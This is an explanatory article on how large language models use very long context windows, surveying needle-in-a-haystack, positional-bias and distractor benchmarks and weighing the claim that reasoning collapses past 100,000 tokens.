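# How language models use very long contexts, and whether reasoning fails past 100,000 tokens

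## The context window and how its use is tested

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next and adding a small piece. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own output. A leading model's window held about six pages of a book in 2020 and several novels in 2026. A model may not use all of that text equally well, and since 2023 researchers have been measuring how uneven the use is and what causes it. A stronger claim is that models stop reasoning properly once the input passes about 100,000 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). Both issues matter for safety because the rules a company gives a model usually come at the very beginning of the window, which may keep filling for hours.

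### Tokens and the size of windows

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It can be a single letter or a short word such as "cat", while a long word is split into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. AI Central's introductory newsletter *The Context Window* puts a 1,000-word email at about 1,300 tokens and a 300-page book at roughly 100,000. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens with about eight English novels of average length, or 50,000 lines of code. The disputed threshold of 100,000 tokens is therefore about the length of one book, and a tenth of what many current models accept.

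OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020. GPT-3.5 doubled that, and GPT-4 went from 8,192 in early 2023 to 128,000 by the end of the year. Based on these OpenAI models, Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* proposed a rule like Moore's law, in which the window doubles about every two years. Windows have grown much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023 to June 2025. The largest window in its table is that of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with ten million tokens in April 2025.

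Since then, most leading models have had context windows of about one million tokens. AI Central's *The million token models* counted five models with windows of this size in early 2026. By late 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* listed sixteen Claude models with million-token windows, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

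### What fills the window, and in what order

The model receives its input as one long sequence of text. In a chat, the sequence begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the product). The user's messages and the model's replies follow in order. The model keeps no separate memory of earlier turns, so each time it answers, it reprocesses the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies.

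An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Its context holds more kinds of text than an ordinary chat. The tool definitions come near the start, with the system prompt. After the user's request come the model's thinking (working text that it writes before it answers), its call to a tool, the tool's result, and further rounds of these. Anthropic counts all of this toward the window, including images, documents and the thinking. Its newer models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the context by default, while the software removes it for older models. Since a tool result can be a whole file or web page, an agent can get through 100,000 tokens much faster than a person typing questions.

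The system prompt stays at the start of the context while the text after it grows. A 2,000-token system prompt makes up a fifth of a 10,000-token context but only 0.2 percent of a million-token one, where nearly a million tokens separate it from the next word the model writes.

Anthropic's API rejects input that is too long for the context window, while chat applications can drop the oldest messages first. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary from which the model continues.

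### Attention

A language model stores a vector for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token and, as processing continues, its meaning in context. Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's. In "Mara put the key in the tin and then dropped it", the vector for "it" needs information from "key" or "tin" to represent what Mara dropped. The model scores each earlier token by its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into shares, and mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions.

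Written out, the model computes three vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score of token $j$ for the current token $i$ is the product of a query and a key, scaled by the length $d$ of those vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

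Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. If there are only three tokens to attend to, with scores of 2, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.4, 1 and 1, so the first token gets a weight of 0.79 and the other two share the remaining 0.21. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores but never reduces a weight to zero, so any text added to the input takes a share of the same fixed total. A model runs many of these operations in parallel in each of dozens of layers, and it learns what to score highly during training.

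The formula doesn't account for the order of tokens. If the vectors contained no information about position, rearranging the earlier tokens wouldn't change the sum, so it couldn't be used to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Designers add this information through position codes. One common kind rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the context, so the score between two tokens reflects how far apart they are.

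Context windows were small for so long because the work of attention grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Each token needs a score for every token before it, so 2,048 tokens give about two million pairs to score, and a million tokens give about 500 billion. Some designs reduce this work by letting certain layers attend only to nearby text.

### The needle in a haystack

In the best-known test of a long context window, the tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and then asks the model for it. The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths. According to *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which extends the test, Kamradt introduced it in 2023 with personal essays as the haystack and lengths of up to 200,000 tokens. *NeedleBench* uses invented facts as needles, such as a "legendary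 Stardust Shard" on Emerald Island, so that a model cannot know the answer from its training. A reply scores 100 if it contains any of the expected keywords and 0 otherwise, and the result for a task is the average over all lengths, depths and ten repetitions. This average can hide consistent failures, since a model that always misses the needle in one tenth of the positions, and nowhere else, still gets 90.

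Modern models do very well on this test. Google puts the accuracy of its Gemini models at about 99 percent for a single needle and says it is lower when there are several. Researchers at Chroma, a database company, object that the test measures a narrow skill called lexical retrieval, which means finding a passage by the words it shares with the question. A sentence about a magic shard also stands out among essays on other subjects, and the relevant passage in a real document is rarely so easy to spot.

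Retrieval here means finding and repeating a passage in the context. Reasoning means working out an answer that no single passage contains. Suppose we read on page 40 of a long document that Mara keeps the spare key in the blue tin, and on page 210 that Otto took the blue tin when he moved out. "Where does Mara keep the spare key?" is a retrieval question, because the answer is on page 40 almost word for word. "Who has the spare key now?" is a reasoning question, because answering it requires both pages. Neither Mara nor the key appears on page 210, so searching for the words in the question won't find it. The model first has to use page 40 to connect the key to the tin. A wrong answer to the second question is also harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a page or may have found both and failed to combine them.

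Li and colleagues measured the two abilities side by side. Their reasoning questions use invented family relations, with two to five facts scattered through filler, text that adds length and nothing else. These are the scores of four models of the Qwen-2.5 family, from 2024:

| Model | One needle, 128,000 tokens | Reasoning, 32,000 tokens | Reasoning, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99.89 | 45.93 | 43.92 |
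| Qwen-2.5-32B | 99.60 | 36.14 | 35.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 97.90 | 23.78 | 26.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.35 | 15.64 | 16.90 |

The models were much worse at reasoning than at finding facts. Llama-3.1-70B had an even wider gap, scoring 99.94 for finding a single needle at 128,000 tokens and 18.11 for reasoning. Failure to find several facts doesn't explain the gap, since these models also scored between 97 and 99 when they only had to report several needles. But the two right-hand columns are nearly the same. The Qwen models already did badly on these questions at 32,000 tokens, and four times as much text made them hardly any worse; the two smaller ones did slightly better.

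A second test by the same team has no filler. Every sentence states a family relation that the answer depends on, and the number of sentences rises from 2 to 512. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, answered every question correctly with four facts, 40 percent with 64 and 2.5 percent with 512. The longest of these inputs was only 9,600 tokens. The team checked by hand about a tenth of the errors on questions about a person's eldest ancestor. Among strong models, the most common fault was stopping early and declaring that nothing more followed, although the next link was in the text. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show what current models can do. But because reasoning can collapse in inputs of under 10,000 tokens, a low reasoning score on a long input is not by itself evidence that length is the cause.

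Results from early 2026 show that the size of a context window is a poor guide to how well a model uses it. MRCR v2, a harder variant of the needle test, requires the model to pick out the right one of several similar passages. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on it at a million tokens, up from 18.5 percent for its predecessor. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77 percent at 128,000 tokens but 26.3 percent at a million. AI Central, which compared these results, cautioned that nobody had yet independently verified Anthropic's.

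### What changes when an input grows

Adding another hundred pages between an instruction and a question changes three things at once. The instruction is further from the question and at a different relative depth in the window, the new pages may contain distractors (passages that resemble the needed one or suggest a wrong answer), and the whole input is longer. If accuracy falls, any of these changes could be the cause, and each has a different remedy. The first calls for moving the instruction, the second for removing the distractors, and the third for shortening the input.

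A fair experiment changes the passage's position, the surrounding text or the input's length, and holds the other two fixed. To test position, the tester moves the same passage within the same text. To test the surrounding text, the tester replaces harmless filler with distractors of equal length. Length is harder to isolate, because adding text around the passage moves it further from the start of the input, the end, or both. Experimenters therefore have to choose what to hold fixed, such as the passage's relative depth or its distance to the question, and should report their choice. They also have to keep the task the same. The family-relations test without filler breaks this rule by design, as each added sentence also adds a step of reasoning. *Context Rot*, the Chroma report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), kept its tasks deliberately simple to isolate length, and still found that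 accuracy fell, though unevenly, as inputs grew.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that models "cannot handle long contexts" may be making either of two claims. The weaker one is that a model's accuracy varies with where a passage is in the input, what surrounds it and how long the input is. Few would dispute this now. Anthropic, which sells models with million-token windows, warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. It calls this context rot, an informal name that dates from June 2025.

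The strong form of the claim is that reasoning fails past a threshold near 100,000 tokens. If it is right, accuracy on a fixed reasoning task should hold up until about 100,000 tokens and drop soon afterwards, at about the same length in different models, while the models can still find the facts they need. A gradual decline in accuracy from a thousand tokens to a million would confirm the weak form and count against the strong one. The choice of task also matters, because a model's effective context length (the longest input at which it still meets a stated standard of accuracy on a stated test) can be much longer on one test than on another.

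The Qwen scores on either side of the supposed threshold show no such drop. But they are weak evidence, because they cover only one family of older models at two lengths, and the reasoning scores were already below 50 at 32,000 tokens, which left little room for a collapse.

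## How a passage's position changes whether it is used

A model can answer a question correctly when the passage it needs comes first in the input, but get it wrong when that passage is in the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed this by moving one passage through an otherwise unchanged text. The models it tested are obsolete and its inputs were short, so its numbers are now only of historical interest, but much of the later work on position builds on its design.

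### The U-shaped curve

Liu and colleagues built their main task to resemble a search engine that passes its results to a language model. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and, for each one, the Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. A search program picked the distractors, which were the Wikipedia passages most relevant to the question that didn't contain the answer. The model received 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of them with the answer, and then the question. With 20 documents, the input was about 3,000 tokens long. They tested the effect of position by changing only the order of the documents.

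The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 documents, by the position of the document that held the answer. The last two columns show the scores with no documents and with only the document that held the answer.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents | Answer document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
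| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first document to the tenth, then rose about nine when it moved to the last, so its scores form a U when plotted against position. The other models fit this pattern less well. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points between their best and worst positions, and LongChat-13B did well when the answer was in the first document but much worse when it was in any other.

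GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth document (53.8 percent) than with no documents (56.1 percent), when it had to rely on what it had learned in training. Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which instructed the model to use only the documents provided and so discouraged it from answering from memory. The other three models did better with documents than without them, wherever the answer was.

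A larger window didn't help. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the window scored 54.1 percent with the answer in tenth place, practically the same as the standard version. Liu and colleagues also tried shuffling the distractors and replacing them with random Wikipedia passages, but accuracy was still lower when the answer was in the middle. GPT-4, which they ran on 500 of the questions, scored higher but also did worse with the answer in the middle.

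The second task in "Lost in the Middle" uses no natural language. The model gets a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and has to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly throughout the list. The large-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent accuracy at its worst position in the longest list, which was about 15,000 tokens. When the prompt gave the identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model got every case right, though that change hardly affected the document task. So even in 2023, whether a model was weaker in the middle of the window depended on the model, the task and the prompt.

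### Position in newer models

In later studies with longer inputs, placing a passage at the beginning helped less reliably than placing it at the end. *HELMET* (2024), a test suite with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, placed the needed passage at six depths. Models generally did best when the passage was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the very start.

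*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) may reconcile this with the U-shape, which it found was strongest when inputs filled no more than half of a model's window. In fuller windows, the advantage of being near the start weakened but the advantage of being near the end held, so accuracy fell with distance from the end. If this pattern is general, the start of the input is a good place for a system prompt early in a session but a poor one when the window is nearly full, at least for looking up facts.

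Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested the widest range of positions in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They hid a paragraph of invented facts in text from Balzac's novels, at ten depths and ten lengths up to each model's full window, and asked 30 questions each time. Some questions required copying a fact and others drawing an inference from it. Results differed greatly among the four models, all from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with up to a million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with up to 128,000, repeated the facts almost perfectly from every depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80 percent at the halfway point. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly less accurate in the middle than at either end, and its accuracy on inference questions fell to nearly 50 percent there. These results are averages over all lengths, so they don't show at what length accuracy in the middle began to drop.

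In a separate run with full context windows, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili placed ten facts in the text. GPT-5 mini reported all ten when they were near the two ends and none when they were clustered in the middle. The researchers take this as proof of a structural weakness, but each set of ten answers came from a single prompt, so one bad reply could have produced the whole difference.

The effect of position also depends on the task. For exact look-ups, such as finding the result for a particular drug, target and assay, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss of accuracy in the middle, even with Claude's context window 97.5 percent full. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test, models did worst in the middle on tasks about single words and whole paragraphs. Most of them did best there when filling in a missing sentence, which *MGAL* attributes to superficial cues such as connecting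 words rather than better comprehension.

The wording and layout of the prompt can also change how much a passage's position matters. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, reran the ten-document version of the 2023 test on small, older models. For a standard attention-based model, the first document's advantage over the middle shrank from 7 points to half a point under a different prompt template. Another model, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention, had no such advantage when the question came only after the documents, but had a 10-point advantage when the question also came before them.

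Further training on long texts can reduce a model's weakness with passages in the middle of its input. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model, Hunyuan-A13B, through such training. At first the model was bad at finding needles placed 30 to 80 percent of the way into inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but it improved as training went on.

But *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that two models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still did worst on a simple look-up task when the supporting sentence was near the middle, even though the inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. The paper compared different questions whose supporting sentences happened to be in different places, which is weaker evidence than moving the same sentence to different positions.

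### Moving the task itself

Most of these tests change the position of a fact and keep the question fixed, but *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the position of the question. Its test, Context Rot Evaluation (separate from the Chroma report), places a complete problem inside filler text, so the model doesn't have to collect scattered facts before it can start.

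The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the main comparison, each problem is either at the end of the input or in the middle, with filler on both sides. The inputs are about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long. The filler is other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. The test covers nine models, with 50 problems per condition. Four of the models are newer releases from companies that already had a model in the first group of five. No problem is at the start of the input, so the test can detect lower accuracy in the middle than at the end, but not a U-shaped pattern.

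The table gives the change in accuracy on the maths problems, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

| Model | Worked solutions, 8,000 tokens | Worked solutions, 32,000 | Worked solutions, 64,000 | Unanswered problems, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 | −88 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −94 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −8 | −16 | −32 | −54 |
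| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 | −48 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 0 | +2 | +2 | −50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −2 | −2 | −4 | −18 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −2 | +2 | −34 |

When the problems were placed among worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of those at the end of a 64,000-token input and 8 percent of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points at that length, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nothing at any length. When the problems were placed among unanswered problems, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points at every length. The loss didn't always grow with length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens and 18 at 64,000.

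Filler made of unrelated prose did much less harm. At 8,000 tokens, all five older models scored within 4 points of what they scored with the problem at the end, and three of them still did at 64,000. Qwen was the clear exception, losing about 30 points at both of the longer lengths. For most of the older models, then, putting the problem in the middle lowered scores only when the surrounding text resembled the problem. Zhang and colleagues report no runs with unrelated prose for the newer models.

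The science questions show the same effect, but the evidence is weaker. At 8,000 tokens, with worked solutions as filler, all nine models did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's loss was statistically significant. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 22 points and its predecessor lost 6, whereas on the maths problems the predecessor lost more.

### What the models answered instead

For the five older models, with either kind of maths filler, 76 percent of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 percent when the problem was at the end. Some matches are accidental, because answers to school maths problems are often small whole numbers, and the 22 percent gives a rough idea of how many. The higher rate in the middle suggests that models often solved a filler problem instead or copied its solution. With worked solutions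 as filler at 8,000 tokens, every wrong answer from Qwen matched the answer to the last filler problem.

Other models failed in other ways. With worked solutions at 64,000 tokens, 98 percent of errors in the middle position matched for Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash, but only 55 percent did for GLM-4.7-FlashX. DeepSeek-V3.2 made few errors at 8,000 tokens, and less than a fifth of them matched.

The large losses among unanswered problems may come partly from models solving the wrong problem. When an input contains a great many unanswered maths problems, the model has to work out which one to solve before it can start on the maths, and a model that chooses the wrong one may still be reasoning well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully separate an effect of position from distraction by similar questions.

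### Repeating the task

To check whether the models could still solve the problems, Zhang and colleagues ran two more versions at 8,000 tokens, giving each model the filler that had lowered its score the most. One version had two copies of the problem in the middle, and the other had one copy in the middle and one at the end. In the second version, all nine models scored within 4 points of their usual score when the problem was at the end.

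At 64,000 tokens, they tried this on the four older models that had lost accuracy among worked solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 recovered to within 2 points of their end scores. Qwen reached 84 percent, compared with its usual 94, and GLM-4.7-FlashX reached 78 percent, compared with 90. They didn't test the newer models this way at that length.

The probe shows that a model can still do the maths with 8,000 tokens of filler, but it shows much less about why the middle copy fails. Adding a copy at the end turns the input into the ordinary end condition with one more problem in the filler, so a model could do well while ignoring the middle copy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the extra copy also makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more conspicuous all at once, and they warn against treating it as a practical fix. The shortfalls at 64,000 tokens are only five and six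 problems out of 50, which chance could easily produce.

The version with two copies in the middle is in some ways more informative, because neither copy is at the end. Qwen stayed at 4 percent, but MiMo-v2-Flash rose from 22 to 70 percent and Kimi k2.5 from 40 to 92 percent. For those two models, a good part of the loss seems to have depended on how much the problem stood out from the surrounding text, not only on its distance from the end.

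### How far the numbers can be trusted

With 50 problems per condition, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. Of the 27 comparisons in the first three columns of losses in the table above, only six are significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Three are from Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The other three are the losses of the two MiMo models and GLM-4.7-FlashX at 64,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash's losses of 12 and 24 points at the shorter lengths weren't significant, so the evidence that its problem grows with length comes mostly from the increase to 64,000 tokens.

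When DeepSeek-V3.2 was retested at the longest length with a different random seed, its score for problems in the middle of the input, among unanswered problems, rose from 76 to 90 percent. Measured against the same end score, its loss would shrink from 22 points to 8. The largest losses of the newer models are more reliable. GLM-5.1 solved 50 out of 50 problems at the end of a 64,000-token input and 25 out of 50 in the middle among unanswered problems, a difference that sampling error can't plausibly explain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 16-point loss at 32,000 tokens, at the low end of the range, is a fall from 50 problems to 42, which wouldn't pass the strict test that Zhang and colleagues applied to the worked-solution results.

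### Above 100,000 tokens

All of these inputs are much shorter than the 100,000 tokens past which reasoning supposedly fails. As of October 2026, no published test seems to have placed the same passage or task at different positions in inputs longer than that with a model released in 2026. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested inputs of up to a million tokens, but with models from 2025, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash had a context window of more than 272,000 tokens. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design, combining ten positions with four levels of distractor similarity, but its inputs stop at 32,000 tokens.

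Two studies test 2026 models past 100,000 tokens, but they examine what makes long tasks difficult in general. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The models did well on several of the basic tasks, but their scores fell steeply as the tasks got harder. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. It measured how scattered the evidence was by the share of the irrelevant text that lay between the first and last pieces of evidence. Accuracy fell sharply with length when the evidence was widely scattered and stayed fairly stable when it was close together.

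That measure can't detect a position effect, because evidence that is close together gets the same low value whether it is at the start, middle or end of a document. The evidence also stayed where it was in the original documents, so, as Qin and colleagues note, the results are associations rather than the effects of moving the evidence.

### What standard tests and vendors report

The design of the usual tests partly explains this gap. Zhang and colleagues examined 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that varied position, filler and length together for a reasoning task. The needle test and RULER, a larger suite of the same kind, control position but mainly test retrieval. Six benchmarks, including LongBench and SCROLLS, use real documents and leave the relevant passage where it appears in the source. BABILong and LongReason test reasoning, but position is a secondary concern in BABILong,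 and LongReason only compares placing the question before the text with placing it after.

They also checked what four companies had published by 10 May 2026 about their flagship models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. In their main result tables, the companies reported none of the 28 possible results for the four models on seven families of long-context tests, but 20 of 28 on seven coding and agent tests. Secondary tables included four long-context results, three of them for a small stand-in model that GLM-5.1's developers had used to choose a design.

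This count overstates the gap because some of the seven families, including LongBench, don't control position, so a good score on them wouldn't have ruled out poor use of passages in the middle. The audit also didn't cover MRCR, the test with several similar needles, or Anthropic and Google, which have both published MRCR results. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter standard than a single average score. Under their standard, anyone who claims that a model uses long contexts robustly has to show that its scores at its best and worst positions differ very little.

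## How surrounding text interferes

When Zhang and colleagues put the problem in the middle of the input, most of the wrong answers they collected from older models were correct answers to filler problems. Surrounding text can therefore supply a plausible wrong answer. It can also make the right answer harder to find, especially when the passage and the question use different words for the same thing.

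### Needles that share no words with the question

In the ordinary needle test, a model can find the needle by matching its words to those in the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) prevents this. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and infer that Yuki has been there. The haystacks consist of short book snippets in random order.

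Each model's base score is its accuracy on the same kind of question in inputs of 250 to 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the final version of the paper scored less than half their base score. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, but its score still fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent. An earlier version of the paper reported that 10 of 12 models scored less than half their base score, and those figures are still cited.

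Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* code page lists 22 models, the newest from mid-2025, and 18 of them had lost more than half their base score by 32,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 22. A dash means there is no score for that length.

| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 69.7 | 64.7 |
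| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 94.4 | 79.4 | 57.9 | 48.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4 | 77.9 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 33.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 59.5 | 42.7 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 45.7 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.7 | 50.8 | 26.9 | 21.6 | – | – |

Adobe Research defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85 percent of its base score. Llama 4 Scout has a window of ten million tokens but an effective length of only 1,000. GPT-4.1 has the longest effective length, at 16,000 tokens.

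Most of the drop in score comes well before 100,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 lost ten points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens and only five between 64,000 and 128,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost half its remaining score between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, but it had already lost most of its original score by then.

Hong and colleagues object that NoLiMa doesn't isolate the effect of missing word overlap, because 72.4 percent of its question-needle pairs also require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is. This is a fair criticism of what the test measures, but it doesn't explain the decline on longer inputs, since the models had most of this knowledge when the input was short.

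Thinking before answering helps some models, but their accuracy still falls on longer inputs. Adobe Research gave the ten hardest question-needle pairs to several reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 fell from 100 percent on short inputs to 58.5 percent at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1 to 58.6. The older o1 dropped to 31.1 percent, below GPT-4o's 38.5 percent without any written reasoning.

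### Similar needles in 2026

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a full set of NoLiMa scores for a leading model released that year. LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 32K* leaderboard lists only one score, a self-reported 54.5 percent for OpenBMB's MiniCPM-SALA.

The nearest substitute is *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), which placed a few NoLiMa needles in inputs of up to a million characters (roughly 240,000 tokens). In one version, a second needle supplies the missing knowledge. To answer who can't eat brandade, for example, a model must combine the first needle, that Stuart is a vegan, with the second, that brandade is a fish dish. GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, answered 79 percent of these questions correctly, GPT-OSS-120B 28 percent, and a small Nemotron model 12 percent. This version is easier than the original in one respect, because the second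 needle and the question share the word "brandade".

The models also had to cite the lines they used. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each needle at least 95 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first needle 65 percent of the time and the second only 21 percent. Some of the missing citations for the second needle may be harmless, since a model that learned what brandade is during training doesn't need that needle. But this doesn't explain the missing citations for the first needle, because nothing else in the text identifies Stuart as a vegan.

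Asking for citations raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points at lengths between 300,000 and 900,000 characters without a second needle. This suggests the models sometimes miss a passage they could have found. However, there were so few needles that a gain of this size amounts to only a few more correct answers at each length.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran a test with much more helpful wording, hiding two facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts. In one example, the two facts are that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai, and the question is which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly in at least 98 percent of 100 trials at every length, up to a million characters. These models could therefore find and combine two facts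 in inputs more than twice the supposed 100,000-token threshold, provided the question shared words with both facts and the filler didn't resemble them. The test requires only one step of reasoning, so the models might still fail on harder problems at that length.

### Chroma's needle experiments

*Context Rot*, by Hong and colleagues at Chroma, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, which searches a collection of documents and passes only the relevant pieces to a model, so it stands to gain if customers conclude that filling the context window with whole documents works badly. It released the code for its experiments, so others can check the results.

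Hong and colleagues ran the needle tests at eight input lengths, up to each model's full window, and placed the needle at eleven positions. The haystacks were research papers or Paul Graham's essays. For the essays, the question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" They wrote eight needles that answered it, some worded much like the question and others more loosely related to it.

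They measured closeness with embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity of a question with vector $u$ and a needle with vector $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Averaged over five embedding models, the values ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essay needles and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the research paper needles.

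On short inputs, the better models did well even with the needles least similar to their questions. As the inputs grew, accuracy fell for all needles, but it fell faster for the less similar ones. This supports NoLiMa's main finding and shows that the effect varies with the degree of similarity. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in Liu and colleagues' 2023 test.

### Distractors

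In the next experiment, Hong and colleagues used a needle that was easy to find. It gave weekly writing as the best tip the author had got from a college classmate. They then added one or all four of these distractors at random positions in the haystack:

- the best tip from a college *professor*;
- the *worst* advice from the college classmate;
- the best advice from a classmate in *high school*;
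- advice from the college classmate that the writer *no longer* thinks is the best.

Each distractor repeats most of the question's words and differs from a correct answer in one detail. Word overlap helps a model find the needle in an ordinary test, but here it also leads the model to the wrong sentences. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these losses grew as the input got longer. In one combination of haystack and needle, the high-school sentence lowered accuracy more than the other distractors did. When all four were present, it and the "worst advice" sentence appeared most often in wrong answers.

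The model families failed differently. Claude models invented the fewest answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer. GPT models invented the most, often stating them confidently. Invented answers and replies that no answer could be found both count as errors, so two models with the same score could pose quite different risks to a user who can't check the source.

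Filler can also lower accuracy when it doesn't contain a rival answer. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier test, Latent List, in which a model works out the result of a series of operations on a Python list. Adding operations that cancel each other out lowered accuracy more than adding print statements, though neither changes the answer. A likely reason is that a model can skip a print statement but has to work through the operations to determine that they cancel out.

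### The topic and order of the haystack

If filler is harmful because it resembles the needle, a needle should be harder to find among text on its own topic. Hong and colleagues tested this by putting the needles about writing advice and those about research papers into both haystacks. Models did better with the research needles among the essays, where those needles stood out, but did about equally well with either set among the research papers.

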